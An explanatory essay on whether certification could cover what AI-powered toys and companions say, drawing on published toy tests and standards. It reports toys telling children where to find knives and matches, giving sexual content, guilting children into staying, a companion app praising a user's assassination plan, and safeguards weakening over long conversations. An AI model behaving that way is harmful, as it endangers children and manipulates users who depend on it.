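# What a conformity assessment of conversation in consumer devices would require

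## How products are certified, and why a talking device is different

Conformity assessment is the checking that supports a safety mark on a product. In many countries, a toy, kettle or phone charger must meet written requirements before a company may sell it. Someone has to show that it does by testing the product, inspecting it or auditing its manufacturer. The practice developed around hazards that don't change, such as a part small enough to choke a child.

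Toys, speakers and companion robots now hold open-ended conversations. Their replies come from a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue a text piece by piece, and nobody at the manufacturer has read the replies in advance. It is an open question whether certification can cover conversation, and what a certifier would need in order to try.

### The four steps

*Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020), a joint standard from the international standards organizations ISO and IEC, sets out the basic vocabulary. It defines conformity assessment as demonstrating that an object fulfils specified requirements. The object may be a product, service, system, person or organization. A specified requirement is any stated need or expectation, whether detailed or general.

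The work has four steps, described in *Conformity Assessment* (2024) by ILNAS, Luxembourg's standards institute. In selection, the assessor decides which standard applies and what to examine, and takes a sample if examining everything is impossible, as on a production line. In determination, the assessor gathers evidence. Testing measures characteristics by a set procedure, while inspection can rely more on professional judgement. In review and attestation, someone reviews the evidence, decides whether the object meets the requirements and, if it does, issues a statement saying so. If the object changes over time, surveillance repeats these steps at intervals to keep the statement valid. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), a draft guide to designing certification schemes, includes the same steps.

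A statement of conformity covers only the requirements chosen at the start. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, gives the example of a coffee pot. A standard that covers the safety of the cord gives a buyer no assurance about the heating element. By the same logic, mechanical and electrical tests give no assurance about a talking bear's conversation, even if the bear passes all of them.

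A statement of conformity is a declaration when the manufacturer makes it, and a certification when it comes from an organization that is independent of the manufacturer and has no interest as a user. A declaration is still a declaration if the manufacturer hires an outside consultant, because ISO/IEC counts work done on the manufacturer's behalf and under its control as the manufacturer's own. According to Carnahan and Phelps, a declaration is generally enough where a failure would do little harm, where penalties for selling bad products are adequate, or where authorities can remove such products from the market. ILNAS adds the case of new and complex products that the manufacturer understands better than any outside body, which is closer to the case of talking devices. For these products, the manufacturer needs an accredited in-house department that is separate from its design and sales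 staff.

American toy law uses the word "certificate" for what ISO would call a declaration. The maker or importer issues the Children's Product Certificate, as the US Consumer Product Safety Commission explains in *Small Parts Ban and Choking Hazard Labeling*. An independent, third-party laboratory must do the testing behind it.

### Three European routes

EU product laws draw on a common set of conformity assessment procedures, called modules, listed in Decision No 768/2008/EC. Each law specifies which modules manufacturers may use. Three routes matter for a device that talks.

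Under module A, internal production control, the manufacturer carries out the whole assessment itself, and no outside body examines the product before it goes on sale. The manufacturer compiles a technical file with a risk analysis, the applicable requirements and the test reports, keeps production in line with that file, applies the mark and signs a declaration. It must keep the file and the declaration for ten years in case an authority asks for them.

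In Module B, type examination, a notified body examines the product's technical design. A notified body is an organization that an EU country has designated to carry out third-party assessment. It usually tests a specimen "representative of the production envisaged", but the module also allows it to examine documents and critical parts, or documents alone. If the design passes, the body issues a certificate that identifies the approved type. Under Module C, the manufacturer ensures and declares that each unit it produces matches that type. Because the two modules depend on units being the same as the approved type, a manufacturer that modifies the type in a way that may affect conformity must tell the notified body and obtain an additional approval.

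Under Module H, full quality assurance, the notified body examines the company rather than the product. It approves the manufacturer's quality system for design, production and final testing after an audit that includes a visit to the premises. It then returns for periodic audits and may also make unannounced visits, during which it can test products. Under this module, the manufacturer must report any intended change to the quality system, and the notified body decides whether the change requires a reassessment.

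### An ordinary test: the small-parts cylinder

The small-parts cylinder, which toy laboratories use to find choking hazards, is an example of a good test. It is a short tube with a slanted floor. Justice Canada's *Small Parts Cylinder* (2011) specifies an inside diameter of 31.7 mm and a depth that ranges from 25.4 to 57.1 mm because the floor slopes at 45 degrees. According to CPSC, the space approximates the fully expanded throat of a child under three.

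Under the American procedure, set out in eCFR's *Size requirements and test procedure*, the tester places the toy in the cylinder without compressing it. If the toy fits entirely inside, in any orientation, it fails. If it does not fit, the tester tries to break it. CPSC's *Small Parts* lists the methods as impact, flexure, torque, tension and compression, with one set of forces for toys meant for babies up to 18 months and another for those up to three years. The tester then puts each piece that comes off into the cylinder on its own, unless it is an exempt material such as paper, fabric or string. European toy makers also use the cylinder, which is test method 8.2 in CEN's *Safety of toys* (2026), the current European standard for the mechanical properties of toys.

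People made all the difficult judgements in this test before any laboratory ran it. They decided that choking was the hazard, that children under three were at risk, and that a tube of this size could represent their throats. The tester doesn't have to revisit those decisions, so two laboratories on different continents will reach the same verdict on the same wooden bead, and will reach it again next year.

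Laboratories need to work from the same text to reach the same result. The American procedure forbids compressing the object, while the Canadian schedule of 2011 allowed a push of up to 4.45 newtons, about one pound of force, so a piece of soft foam could pass in the United States and fail in Canada. In borderline cases, any error in the American regulator's cylinder favours the maker, because the cylinder may be no larger than the published dimensions and fewer parts fit inside a smaller one.

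### From a question to an answer

A hypothetical plush bear for five-year-olds answers questions. A girl asks it whether she can eat the red berries in the garden.

A microphone picks up the sound, and a speech-recognition program turns it into text, perhaps mishearing "berries" as "cherries". Other software then adds the maker's hidden instructions, about a page telling the model to be friendly, use short sentences and refer anything dangerous to a parent. It may also add the conversation so far and some stored facts about the child. All of this goes to the language model, often over the internet to another company's server. The model generates a reply, a filter checks it and may replace it with something blander, and a speech program reads the result aloud. Toy laboratories know how to examine the stuffing, seams and battery, none of which affects what the toy says.

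If the girl asks again tomorrow, she may get a different answer. Most of this variation is deliberate. A language model computes a probability for every next word or fragment of a word (a "token"), and the software then makes a weighted random draw, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that the reply about the berries has a 90% chance of beginning with "No", a 7% chance of "Some" and a 3% chance of "Yes". Out of a hundred children who ask, about three will hear an answer that begins with "Yes". Each later word depends on the ones before it, so an unlucky first draw can change the whole reply. A setting called temperature controls how readily the software picks less likely words. At zero it should always pick the most likely word, and the same question should always get the same answer.

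In practice it often does not, because computers round their numbers, so the order of an addition can change its result. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 and then adding another 4 gives 1,000, because each sum is rounded down, but adding the 4s together first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The main cause of the varying answers is server load, according to a passage that the software developer Willison (2025) picked out from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines. Many engineers had blamed graphics chips for doing their sums in an unpredictable order, but the post points out that a chip which repeats the same large multiplication on the same data gives results that are identical to the last bit. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the size of each batch depends on how many people are using the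 server. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that with a different batch size, the software may split up the work differently and add the numbers in a different order, which can change the bear's answer.

This matters more when the model is less certain. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared word probabilities across several models, chips and batch sizes. Probabilities close to 0 or 1 hardly moved, while those between 0.2 and 0.8 shifted enough to alter the text when the temperature was above zero. A refusal that the model is almost certain to give is therefore less likely to change than a borderline answer.

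Engineers can remove the numerical part of the problem. Thinking Machines released code that keeps the order of operations fixed whatever the batch size, and ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with fully repeatable results. With the temperature also set to zero, such a bear would always give the same reply to the same input. That would help a laboratory reproduce a failure it had found, but it would help much less in predicting what children will hear, because the input from children varies. A different phrasing, a misheard word or an earlier remark about dinosaurs changes the input and may change the reply.

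### The argument that nobody can certify conversation

A sceptic can build a case against certification out of the features that make the cylinder work. It has three premises:

1. A certificate needs a requirement that two laboratories would apply alike.
2. It needs a test whose result also holds for use that nobody tested.
3. It needs the units on sale to stay like the unit in the laboratory.

The international and European rules for drafting standards, as summarized by ILNAS, support the demand that laboratories agree. Under these rules, a standard should contain only the requirements necessary for repeatable and reproducible results. An obvious requirement for the bear is that it must not encourage a child to do something dangerous. Suppose it says of the berries, "Ask a grown-up first, but the birds think they're yummy!" One tester passes this because it sends the child to an adult, while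 another fails it because it makes the berries sound delicious. Neither has misread the rule, and they have no physical test, such as dropping a part into a tube, to settle the disagreement.

With ordinary toys, it is easy to overlook the requirement that a test result hold for untested uses, because physics normally ensures that it does. If a bear's eye stays on under a strong pull, it will normally stay on under a weaker one, so one harsh test covers many gentler ones. Conversational requests have no comparable scale from harsh to gentle. A model that refuses a crude request for something dangerous may still comply with an innocent-sounding one, and a good answer to one question is weak evidence of how the model will later answer a differently worded one.

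The scale of use makes this worse. Suppose 100,000 of the invented bears are in use, each holding two conversations a day. That is 200,000 conversations a day, or 73 million a year. A laboratory that ran 10,000 test conversations, a very large number for human testers, would cover as many as the bears hold in about 72 minutes. If one conversation in a million went badly wrong, the laboratory would very probably see none of them, while families would experience about 73 a year.

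Type examination fails most visibly because it requires every unit to match the approved specimen. Modules B and C work because a factory can make copies of that specimen and the copies do not change after they leave. The bear's words, however, come from a server. The maker can rewrite the hidden instructions in an afternoon, and the company that supplies the model can replace it. Either change will make all 100,000 bears, and the specimen in the laboratory, talk differently by the evening without anyone touching them.

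The three demands come from the way beads and kettles are certified, but the general framework is looser. ISO/IEC standards allow general requirements and inspection by professional judgement, surveillance covers products that change, and module H approves a company's way of working rather than a fixed specimen. A talking device might therefore be certifiable even though it seems to meet none of the three demands, which is the sceptic's reason for calling a certificate for its conversation meaningless. It is harder to say whether a certificate issued on this looser basis would tell a parent anything worth knowing, since a parent who sees a safety mark on a bear is likely to expect the kind of assurance that the cylinder gives.

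## Which conversations would count as unsafe

The sceptic's first premise was that a certificate needs a requirement that two laboratories would apply in the same way. Whether this is possible for conversation depends on what the requirement is. Standards committees start writing a safety requirement by asking who could get hurt, and how.

### Hazard, harm and risk

ISO/IEC Guide 51 (2014), which committees use when they write about safety, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Safety means freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so a safe product may still hurt someone occasionally. What counts as tolerable depends on the context and on society's current values.

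These definitions fit speech easily when it leads to a cut, a burn or a poisoning, but less well when it leads to fear, shame or attachment. The 1999 edition of the guide used the phrase "physical injury", and the 2014 edition dropped the word "physical". The newer wording can cover damage to mental health, but it doesn't specify how much distress counts as damage. If a toy says something that makes a child cry for ten minutes, that probably isn't damage, but a month of bad sleep may be.

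Some faults make a product bad but not hazardous. *AI-Powered "Safe Roleplay" Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves* (Tangermann, 2026) describes tests by NBC News in which some talking toys switched from English to Mandarin without warning and others struggled to spell "apple". In the same tests, however, a plush cat advertised for children as young as three described real massacres in graphic detail. Its account was broadly accurate but still unsuitable for a three-year-old.

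Harm from speech usually requires a chain of events in which a child asks something, the device answers badly, the child acts on the answer, and the action causes an injury. Nearly all the published evidence concerns the device's answer. OECD's *AI Toys Expose Children to Inappropriate and Dangerous Content* (2025), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, classes one set of toy tests as a hazard rather than an incident because the press had reported no harm to a child. Ordinary toy testing also identifies hazards without observing injuries. For example, a laboratory checks whether a part fits inside the small-parts cylinder to determine whether a young child could choke on it.

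### One dangerous answer

The best-known tests come from the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group that has published a toy-safety survey for four decades. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four toys with built-in chatbots for the latest edition they worked on, *Trouble in Toyland 2025*. One could not hold an internet connection, so they fully tested only three: Grok, a stuffed rocket made by Curio; Miko 3, a small robot on wheels; and Kumma, a teddy bear made by FoloToy.

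The researchers asked about finding and using guns, knives, matches, pills and plastic bags. Grok declined to answer most of these questions but suggested looking for plastic bags in a kitchen drawer. Miko 3, with the user's age set to five, said where to look for bags and matches. Kumma said where to look for knives, pills, matches and bags. It said the user might find knives "in a kitchen drawer or in a knife block", then advised asking an adult for help.

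PIRG tested seven toys in 2026. According to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026), two of them gave sexually explicit answers and directions to dangerous objects. The GoLabs AI Panda listed ten places to find knives and gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match. The other toy was the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, which Alilo markets for children aged three and up. PIRG had also received sexually explicit answers from the bunny in 2025, when it tested the toy separately after surveying four others. Alilo said then that it was conducting a "rigorous and detailed review". Kumma had been the worst of the 2025 toys but now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. Makers can evidently fix much of this behavior, but an announcement that they are working on it is poor evidence that they have fixed it.

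Neither year's results give a failure rate. Murray and colleagues noted that the toys often answered the same question differently, and they presented the replies as a sample. *AI Toys*, from Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, comes closer to one. It covers three toys, Grem, Bondu and Miko 3, which the nonprofit's testers used through accounts with set ages. Carley (2026), in *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales*, reports that more than a quarter of the responses were unsuitable for children, with content about drugs, sex and risky activities. That doesn't mean a quarter of what children hear is unsuitable, because testers who ask about drugs will get more bad answers than a child who wants to talk about dinosaurs.

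### From a worry to a requirement

A parent might worry that a toy could help a small child get hold of something dangerous. Two laboratories would interpret "help", "small" and "dangerous" differently, so a committee would have to replace each word with a criterion the laboratories could check.

It would start with age. Common Sense Media (2026) advises against AI toys for children aged five and under and urges caution for those aged six to twelve. *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (Klein, 2026), a news story about the same advice, gives the groups as under five and six to thirteen, which leaves out five-year-olds. The same slip in a standard would decide whether the hypothetical bear from the berry example needed testing at all. The committee could not rely on the maker's label alone, either. Daily Voice reported that campaigners who searched Amazon in 2026 found many listings that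 promoted toys for three-year-olds while showing an age setting of 16 to 18. Under Guide 51, standards writers consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, so the age band should be based on the children who are likely to use the toy.

Next comes context. The bear cannot tell whether an adult is in the room, so a cautious committee would write the rule for a child who is alone. Then it has to say what a breach is. Kumma's answer about the knives is as ambiguous as the bear's about the berries, since it gives a location and also recommends asking an adult. The committee might decide that the recommendation is no excuse, because by then the child has already heard where to look. To deal with severity it would list the objects. The result might read:

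> In a conversation with a child aged three to five, the device shall not name a place where knives, matches, medicines, bleach or firearms may be found, or explain how to reach, open or use them. Telling the child to ask an adult does not excuse a breach. No more than 1 in 40 conversations in which a child asks about these objects may contain a breach.

Two testers using this text would both count Kumma's knife answer as a breach, along with the panda's list and Miko 3's suggestions for matches. None of the Grok answers that PIRG published would be a breach, but at least one would be if the committee added plastic bags to the text's list. That depends on a judgement about suffocation, which the committee makes in advance, much as an earlier committee chose what width to assume for a young child's throat.

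The tolerated rate is harder to justify. It has to come from the whole chain, including the parts that no laboratory can observe. Take the 100,000 invented bears and their 73 million conversations a year, and suppose that one conversation in 10,000 includes a question about a listed object. That makes 7,300 such conversations. Suppose also that one in 20 children who hear a location goes to look, and that one in ten of those gets hurt. If the bear always gave the location, the expected number of injuries would be

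7,300 × 1/20 × 1/10 = 36.5 a year.

To bring that down to one injury a year, the bear could give the location in at most 1 of every 36.5 of these conversations, and 1 in 40 is slightly stricter. But if half the children went to look, instead of one in 20, the limit would be 1 in 365. An experiment can't settle which is right, because it would mean sending five-year-olds to look for knives. The committee would also have to choose between limiting the risk to each child and limiting the total number of injuries, because at the same rate, a bear that sold ten times as well would cause ten times as many. It would probably want a separate, much lower limit for firearms and medicines, where a single injury can be fatal.

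A rule this precise is also narrow, and doesn't cover berries, swimming pools or heights. *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves* (Mortimer, 2026) reports that one toy repeated a tester's request for a child to jump off a balcony. That reply contains no listed object, so it would pass. A standard would need many such rules, and new ones whenever testers or families found a danger the committee hadn't thought of. Toy standards have grown in the same way, though from a shorter list of dangers.

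### Knives for the table, a grandmother's death and a secret

Suppose a father asks his five-year-old daughter to set the table, and she asks the bear where the knives are. The draft rule forbids an answer, even though the knives are blunt and an adult has sent her. An exception for harmless purposes would be worse, because the bear cannot check the purpose, and any child who mentioned dinner would get an answer. Refusing does little harm here, since the bear has never seen this kitchen and could only guess from kitchens in general, and her father is probably in the next room. The same refusal would be silly for a ten-year-old who is learning to cook or an adult talking to a kitchen speaker, so whether the rule makes sense depends heavily on the age band.

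One fair objection is that a child who can ask for the knives usually knows which drawer they are in, so the answer adds very little danger. If that is right, the assumption that one child in 20 goes to look because of the answer is too high for knives. It may still be about right for matches, since instructions for lighting one could enable a child to do something she couldn't do before. The committee might reasonably allow a higher rate for knives than for matches.

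A ban on discussing death would be easy to test, but it would produce a toy that changes the subject when a worried child asks, for example, whether his grandmother is going to die. Murray and colleagues count death and religion among the subjects that some parents would rather handle themselves, and the toys they tested responded to these subjects differently. Asked whether God was real, Miko 3 replied that a human could give a better answer, while Kumma explained that people hold different beliefs. Guide 51 ties tolerable risk to the values of society, but families disagree about what a child should hear about death.

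A committee could still forbid graphic detail, any description of methods of killing, and any suggestion that dying would let the boy rejoin someone he misses. For the rest, the maker could declare how its toy handles the subject, and the laboratory could test the toy against that declaration. ISO/IEC's broad definition of a requirement allows this. Some makers already publish something close to a declaration. Curio states in its app that its toys "don't discuss adult themes, violence, politics or other sensitive subjects". But with the age set to five, its toy Grok told PIRG's researchers about the glory of dying in battle in Norse mythology, which is arguably a failure by Curio's own standard.

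The bear might say too much in both of these cases, but it can also say too little. Suppose a girl tells the bear that her uncle hurts her and that this is a secret, and the bear replies that it can't talk about that and suggests a game. A standard that only lists forbidden content would pass this reply because it contains none.

Researchers have seen milder versions of this with real children. The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes a study in which researchers filmed 14 young children playing with Gabbo, a soft toy from Curio, at London children's centres, then interviewed each child and a parent. When a three-year-old said "I'm sad", the toy misheard and answered, "Don't worry! I'm a happy little bot. Let's keep the fun going." When a five-year-old said "I love you", it replied with a reminder to follow the guidelines.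 The researchers kept the study small to watch the play closely, so it can't show how common such replies are, but it does show that a reply can pass a filter for bad words and still leave a child without comfort. Even a correct refusal can be badly worded. TechRadar's *Would you buy your kids an AI teddy bear?* mentions a malfunctioning toy that told children, "I can't help with killing you."

For the girl with the secret, the standard would need duties as well as bans. The device might have to take her seriously, avoid promising to keep the secret, and name an adult she could tell. "Tell your parents" is good advice if the abuser is a neighbour, but it may be dangerous if he is her father. Curio's app gives parents full transcripts of the child's conversations, so her father could read what she said about him. The Cambridge researchers urge makers to consult safeguarding specialists before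 release. Specialists could probably agree on a reply to an explicit disclosure, and a laboratory could then check that the device gives it. But a child may only say that she doesn't like it when her uncle visits, and a laboratory would struggle to specify which remarks like this should trigger the reply. The test method would have to address how far judges agree about them.

### Harm that takes a whole conversation

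Some failures show up only after many turns. When PIRG's researchers raised sex, drugs or violence early in a conversation in 2025, all three toys tended to dodge the subject or refer them to an adult. The researchers then held conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour. Grok stayed within its limits, but Kumma discussed sexual topics in detail and brought up some that the researchers hadn't mentioned. It was running a model from OpenAI, which had acknowledged that August that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". In 2026 the filters on the panda and the bunny also became less reliable as conversations continued.

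Miko 3 avoided the problem almost by accident, because it remembered hardly anything from one question to the next. This probably makes it a duller companion, but it also gives a user less chance to lead it gradually into unsafe answers. A test made of single questions could pass a toy like Kumma, so the requirement has to apply to the fortieth minute as well as the first, and the standard has to state how long a test conversation lasts.

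Pressing a child to stay is another harm of this kind, and it is easier to write a rule for than conversations about knives. Murray and colleagues tested how the toys responded when a user said they had to leave. Miko 3 once answered that it would feel "very sad" if the user went away. Another time, it showed a scared face and proposed a new task. When a researcher said, "I want to play with my friends," it started a nursery-rhyme video. Grok sometimes said a cheerful goodbye and sometimes suggested doing something fun together instead.

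A committee could require that when a child says goodbye, the device ends the conversation in its next reply, without expressing sadness, asking a question or starting an activity. Under that rule, "Catch you later, space explorer" passes, and so does a reminder that the toy will be there next time. The sad reply, the new task and the video all fail. PIRG's researchers couldn't tell whether Miko's maker had meant the video to keep children from leaving, but a laboratory wouldn't need to know, because the rule covers only what the device does.

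Encouraging a delusion is much harder to define. The devices in question include those for adults, which have drawn less attention. When Amazon removed a number of children's chatbot toys in late 2026, AI companions for adults stayed on sale (Giella, 2026, *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*). One criminal case shows the danger. In December 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail, a 19-year-old Englishman, broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. In the preceding weeks he had been talking to a companion he had created on the app Replika. When he told it that he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. The judge who sentenced him in 2023 found that he had become psychotic. Chail used a phone app, but the same conversation could take place through a speaker or a companion robot.

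A rule that a device must not agree with false beliefs would ruin pretend play with a toy. When a child in the Cambridge study offered Gabbo an imaginary present, the toy said that it couldn't open the present and changed the subject. The researchers counted that as a weakness, since pretend play matters in early childhood. A toy should go along with the imaginary present, but a companion should not go along with the assassin. The difference is whether the speaker believes what he or she is saying. Laboratories can script clear cases, such as a man who says that his neighbours are poisoning him and asks how to stop them, and two laboratories might well agree on those. But a wide range of fantasy, religion, conspiracy theory and wishful thinking lies between that man's belief and the child's pretend play, and a written rule would sort much of it arbitrarily.

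### Effects that build up over months

Critics of talking toys often worry more about the cumulative effect of a toy's replies on a child than about any particular reply. Rachel Franz of the campaign group Fairplay, quoted in OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025), argues that the toys displace human contact and play that uses all the senses. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Duckworth (2026), US senators cite the paediatrician Jenny Radesky and the psychologist Jean Twenge for a similar concern that the toys take time from learning and socializing in the real world. Brookings' *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that a good toy is "90% kid and 10% toy".

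These worries are informed, but nobody has yet measured the effect. Murray and colleagues say it is too early for long-term studies. The Cambridge team saw children hug and kiss Gabbo and tell it they loved it, but its lead researcher, Emily Goodacre, cautioned that this might simply reflect vivid imaginations. Most of the parents and educators in that study thought such toys could help children learn to communicate. The effect may also depend on whether the toy replaces time with a friend or time watching television.

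A laboratory cannot test for dependence in the few weeks it has the product. A proper study would follow children with and without the toy for a year or more, and the maker might well have replaced the model inside by the time the results came out.

Product safety does have a way of dealing with slow harms, and lead is the standard example. A child exposed to lead usually shows no symptoms at first, and the damage to learning and behaviour may take years to appear. Instead of waiting for that damage, American regulators limit the total lead in a children's toy to 100 parts per million, which a laboratory can measure without involving any children. The equivalent for talking toys would be limits on features that plausibly cause attachment. Miko 3 has several candidates. It gives users "gems" for each day they play, suggests paid content after a conversation, and comes in a box with a card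 addressed to "Dear best buddy". In a poll by Common Sense Media, only 22% of parents wanted AI toys to act as companions, and 56% explicitly did not. A laboratory could check for daily rewards, sales prompts and claims of friendship more reliably than it could judge most of a toy's replies.

The lead limit, however, rests on decades of research connecting exposure to damage, and no such research exists for gems or declarations of friendship. A committee could still ban them as a precaution, or because most parents dislike them, and two laboratories would apply the ban the same way. But they would be certifying only that the toy lacks these features, which is a weaker claim than that it does not make children dependent.

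The sceptic's first premise is therefore weaker than it looked. For directions to the knives or a refusal to say goodbye, a committee can write rules that two laboratories would mostly apply alike, if it is willing to make some arbitrary-looking choices first. For delusions and hinted disclosures, it can write such rules only for the clear cases. For dependence and lost play, it can write them only for the features suspected of causing those harms. Until researchers have followed children for long enough, a toy could satisfy all of those rules and still do the harm that the critics fear.

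## What exactly the certificate would cover

After a committee writes a rule about knives, it has to decide what the rule applies to. This is obvious for a wooden toy, because the laboratory can hold the thing it certifies, but harder for a talking bear, whose software can change while its name stays the same. Between PIRG's two rounds of tests, FoloToy withdrew Kumma and, according to Santa Clara University, put it back on sale a week later with what the company called reinforced "safety modules". A certificate for "the Kumma teddy bear" would have covered both the version that failed in 2025 and the one that behaved better in 2026.

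The certificate could instead identify the language model, or the full configuration that shapes what the device says: the model version, hidden instructions, filters, memory, speech software and settings. It could also cover the continuing service, meaning everything the maker does to run and update the bear's conversation for as long as families use it.

### Four cases

If the maker of the invented bear replaced only the language model, a certificate for the physical device would still apply, but the bear's replies might be quite different. Hao (2026) measured this kind of difference in *Semantic Variability of LLM-Generated Replies Across LLMs*. Hao took 61 messages that people had written to each other while solving science problems online, gave them to four OpenAI models with the same instruction, and collected 100 replies to each message from each model. A program then scored pairs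 of replies for similarity of meaning, with 1 as the maximum. Two replies from the same model scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on average, and two from different models between 0.44 and 0.60. These scores don't measure safety, and two good answers can differ a lot. But the scores suggest that a laboratory's results for one model are poor evidence about its replacement.

A certificate for the model would deal with that case, but it would not cover a change to the model's instructions. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) told three models from Google, Mistral and Alibaba, "You are LLaMA, an AI assistant developed by Meta AI." The models then generally claimed to be LLaMA, although some replies still named the real maker. One added sentence could matter more in a toy. If parents complained that the bear was evasive, the maker might add "Always give the child a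 direct answer", and the bear might start telling children where to find knives.

Memory has a similar effect. Hao also compared replies written with and without the earlier conversation, and their typical similarity was 0.40 to 0.45, so adding the history changed the replies at least as much as changing the model did. This is a problem for a configuration certificate, because after a week of use no two bears hold the same memories. The certificate could still fix the rules, such as what the bear stores and for how long, and the laboratory could test the bear with invented memories, such as those of a girl who has told it every day that she is a chef and is allowed to use knives.

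If the owner can choose among three models, four age settings and five languages, and can turn the memory on or off, there are 3 × 4 × 5 × 2 = 120 configurations. The laboratory could concentrate on those it expects to perform worst, or the maker could offer fewer. If owners can connect the bear to any model through their own accounts, the certificate can only cover a list of tested models, and the bear would have to warn the parent, or stop talking, when someone picks another.

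A certificate for the continuing service could remain valid through all four changes, because it would cover how the maker decides on changes and tests them. For the same reason, it would not identify anything a laboratory had found safe. The most workable choice is probably a combination, in which the certificate names the configurations that passed and remains valid only while the maker keeps the service within them. The maker would then have to know its configuration, which may be difficult for the many toy makers that rent the most important part of it.

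### Where the model comes from

For its March 2026 report, *Not for Kids. Found in Toys*, PIRG studied how rented models reach toys. Its researchers applied for developer accounts, which let a company build products on a provider's model. They signed up as "PIRG AI Toy Inc.", as da Costa notes in *20+ "Kids" Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*. Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI required only basic details such as an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked how the researchers would use its models and whether the product was for minors.

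The researchers then used three of the platforms to build chatbots that imitated a teddy bear, each in under 15 minutes. NBC News Clone's *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*, a rewritten copy of an NBC News report, says the three platforms were Google's, Anthropic's and OpenAI's. It adds that Anthropic's extra guidelines for products that serve minors never appeared to developers who registered as individuals instead of organizations.

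The providers' own rules are hard to reconcile with this. OpenAI, Meta and xAI bar children under 13 from their chatbots, and Anthropic bars anyone under 18. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) forbid developers from using the API in a service that is "directed towards or is likely to be accessed by" people under 18. PIRG nevertheless found five toys that claimed to use Google's models, and more than 20 that claimed to use OpenAI's. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 lets minors use the service if a parent consents. But OpenAI's *Business Terms*, which are undated and apparently older, prohibit sending the company personal information about children under 13, which would be hard to avoid with a toy bear that remembers a child's name.

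A certifier would therefore have to read the maker's contract before testing anything. If the contract forbids the use, the provider can cut off access at any time, and the toy will no longer run in its certified configuration. OPB reported that OpenAI suspended FoloToy in November 2025. The certifier also couldn't rely on the box to identify the model inside. PIRG found some toys labelled with misspelled names of OpenAI's products, and some labelled as using both OpenAI's and Google's systems. FoloToy still advertised OpenAI's GPT-5.1 after the suspension, while OpenAI told PIRG that the company's access remained revoked. Landymore mentions three possible explanations: the claim may be false, FoloToy may have opened another account, or it may be using a model that OpenAI lets anyone download.

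### Whether a certified model could count as a certified part

Testing could be divided between components and finished products, as it is for electrical goods. A kettle maker can buy a thermostat already certified for use within stated limits, such as a maximum current and temperature. The laboratory that tests the kettle then checks that the thermostat operates within those limits, rather than testing it from scratch. Since most talking toys depend on a handful of AI companies, certifying a few models once would be much cheaper than examining every toy in full.

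The comparison fails when it comes to limits. A limit on current is a number, and a kettle either exceeds it or doesn't. The equivalent for a model would be a limit on the instructions and conversations under which it behaves well, and nobody knows how to write one that a toy maker could check. A model might pass every test with its provider's standard instructions and fail once a toy maker tells it to be a mischievous pirate. The toy can also fail when each of its parts works acceptably. If the speech software transcribes "berries" as "cherries", the model may give an answer that is sensible for cherries but dangerous for the berries the child asked about.

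A thermostat also does not change after the factory installs it, and its maker vouches for it within its limits. OpenAI promises that its service will match its documentation, but otherwise provides it "as is". The agreement makes customers "solely responsible" for judging whether the output suits their purpose. Google likewise leaves developers to choose the safety settings they need. These terms are ordinary for general-purpose software, but they leave the toy maker to judge what is appropriate for a five-year-old, though it may know much less about the model than the provider does.

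A narrower certificate might work if it covered a sealed package of a frozen model, fixed instructions for a stated age group and a filter. A provider could sell this package and let the toy maker change only the character's name and voice. A laboratory could test the package thoroughly once and then run a shorter test on each finished toy. Anthropic's guidelines for organizations that serve minors include a similar element, a child-safety prompt that the company may provide. Anthropic calls such measures "not infallible" and expects developers to add their own filtering and monitoring, so even with this package the finished toy would need testing.

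### What a configuration record would contain

The certifier would need a written record of what it had tested, detailed enough for someone else to tell whether the bear on sale still matched it. It would have to cover at least these items:

| Item | What the record would state | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Exact version and numerical precision | Model provider |
| Word selection | Temperature, penalties for repeating words, maximum reply length | Toy maker in part, model provider |
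| Hidden instructions | Full text, including anything the provider adds | Toy maker, model provider |
| Filters | Versions, thresholds and replacement replies | Toy maker, model provider |
| Memory | What the bear stores, for how long, and what it passes to the model | Toy maker sets the rules, child supplies the content |
| Speech software | Versions for recognition and for the voice | Toy maker or its supplier |
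| Outside information | Whether the model can search the web or use other services | Toy maker, but outsiders control the content |
| Settings | Every age, language and model on offer, and the defaults | Toy maker sets the options, owner chooses |
| Device and app | Software versions | Toy maker |

The first row is the hardest for a toy maker to fill in. The maker knows the name of the model it rents, but that name may not identify exactly what is running. To save money, providers sometimes store a model's numbers with fewer digits (quantization), which slightly changes the probabilities it assigns to words. Providers also control how words are selected from those probabilities. *API-TAIL* (2026), a study of how to detect substituted models, notes that honest providers use different temperatures, penalties and default instructions, usually without documenting them. The study found that one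 model developer's own service applied a penalty for reusing words.

OpenAI's agreement allows the company to update its services and requires it to notify customers only if an update "materially reduces" what the service can do. An update that made the model more willing to explain how to light a match might not require notice. To complete the record, a toy maker would need a contract that froze the model version and guaranteed notice of any change. A small company with a standard account is unlikely to get one. Even then, the version could be frozen only for a time, because providers retire old models.

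### Checking which model is behind the bear

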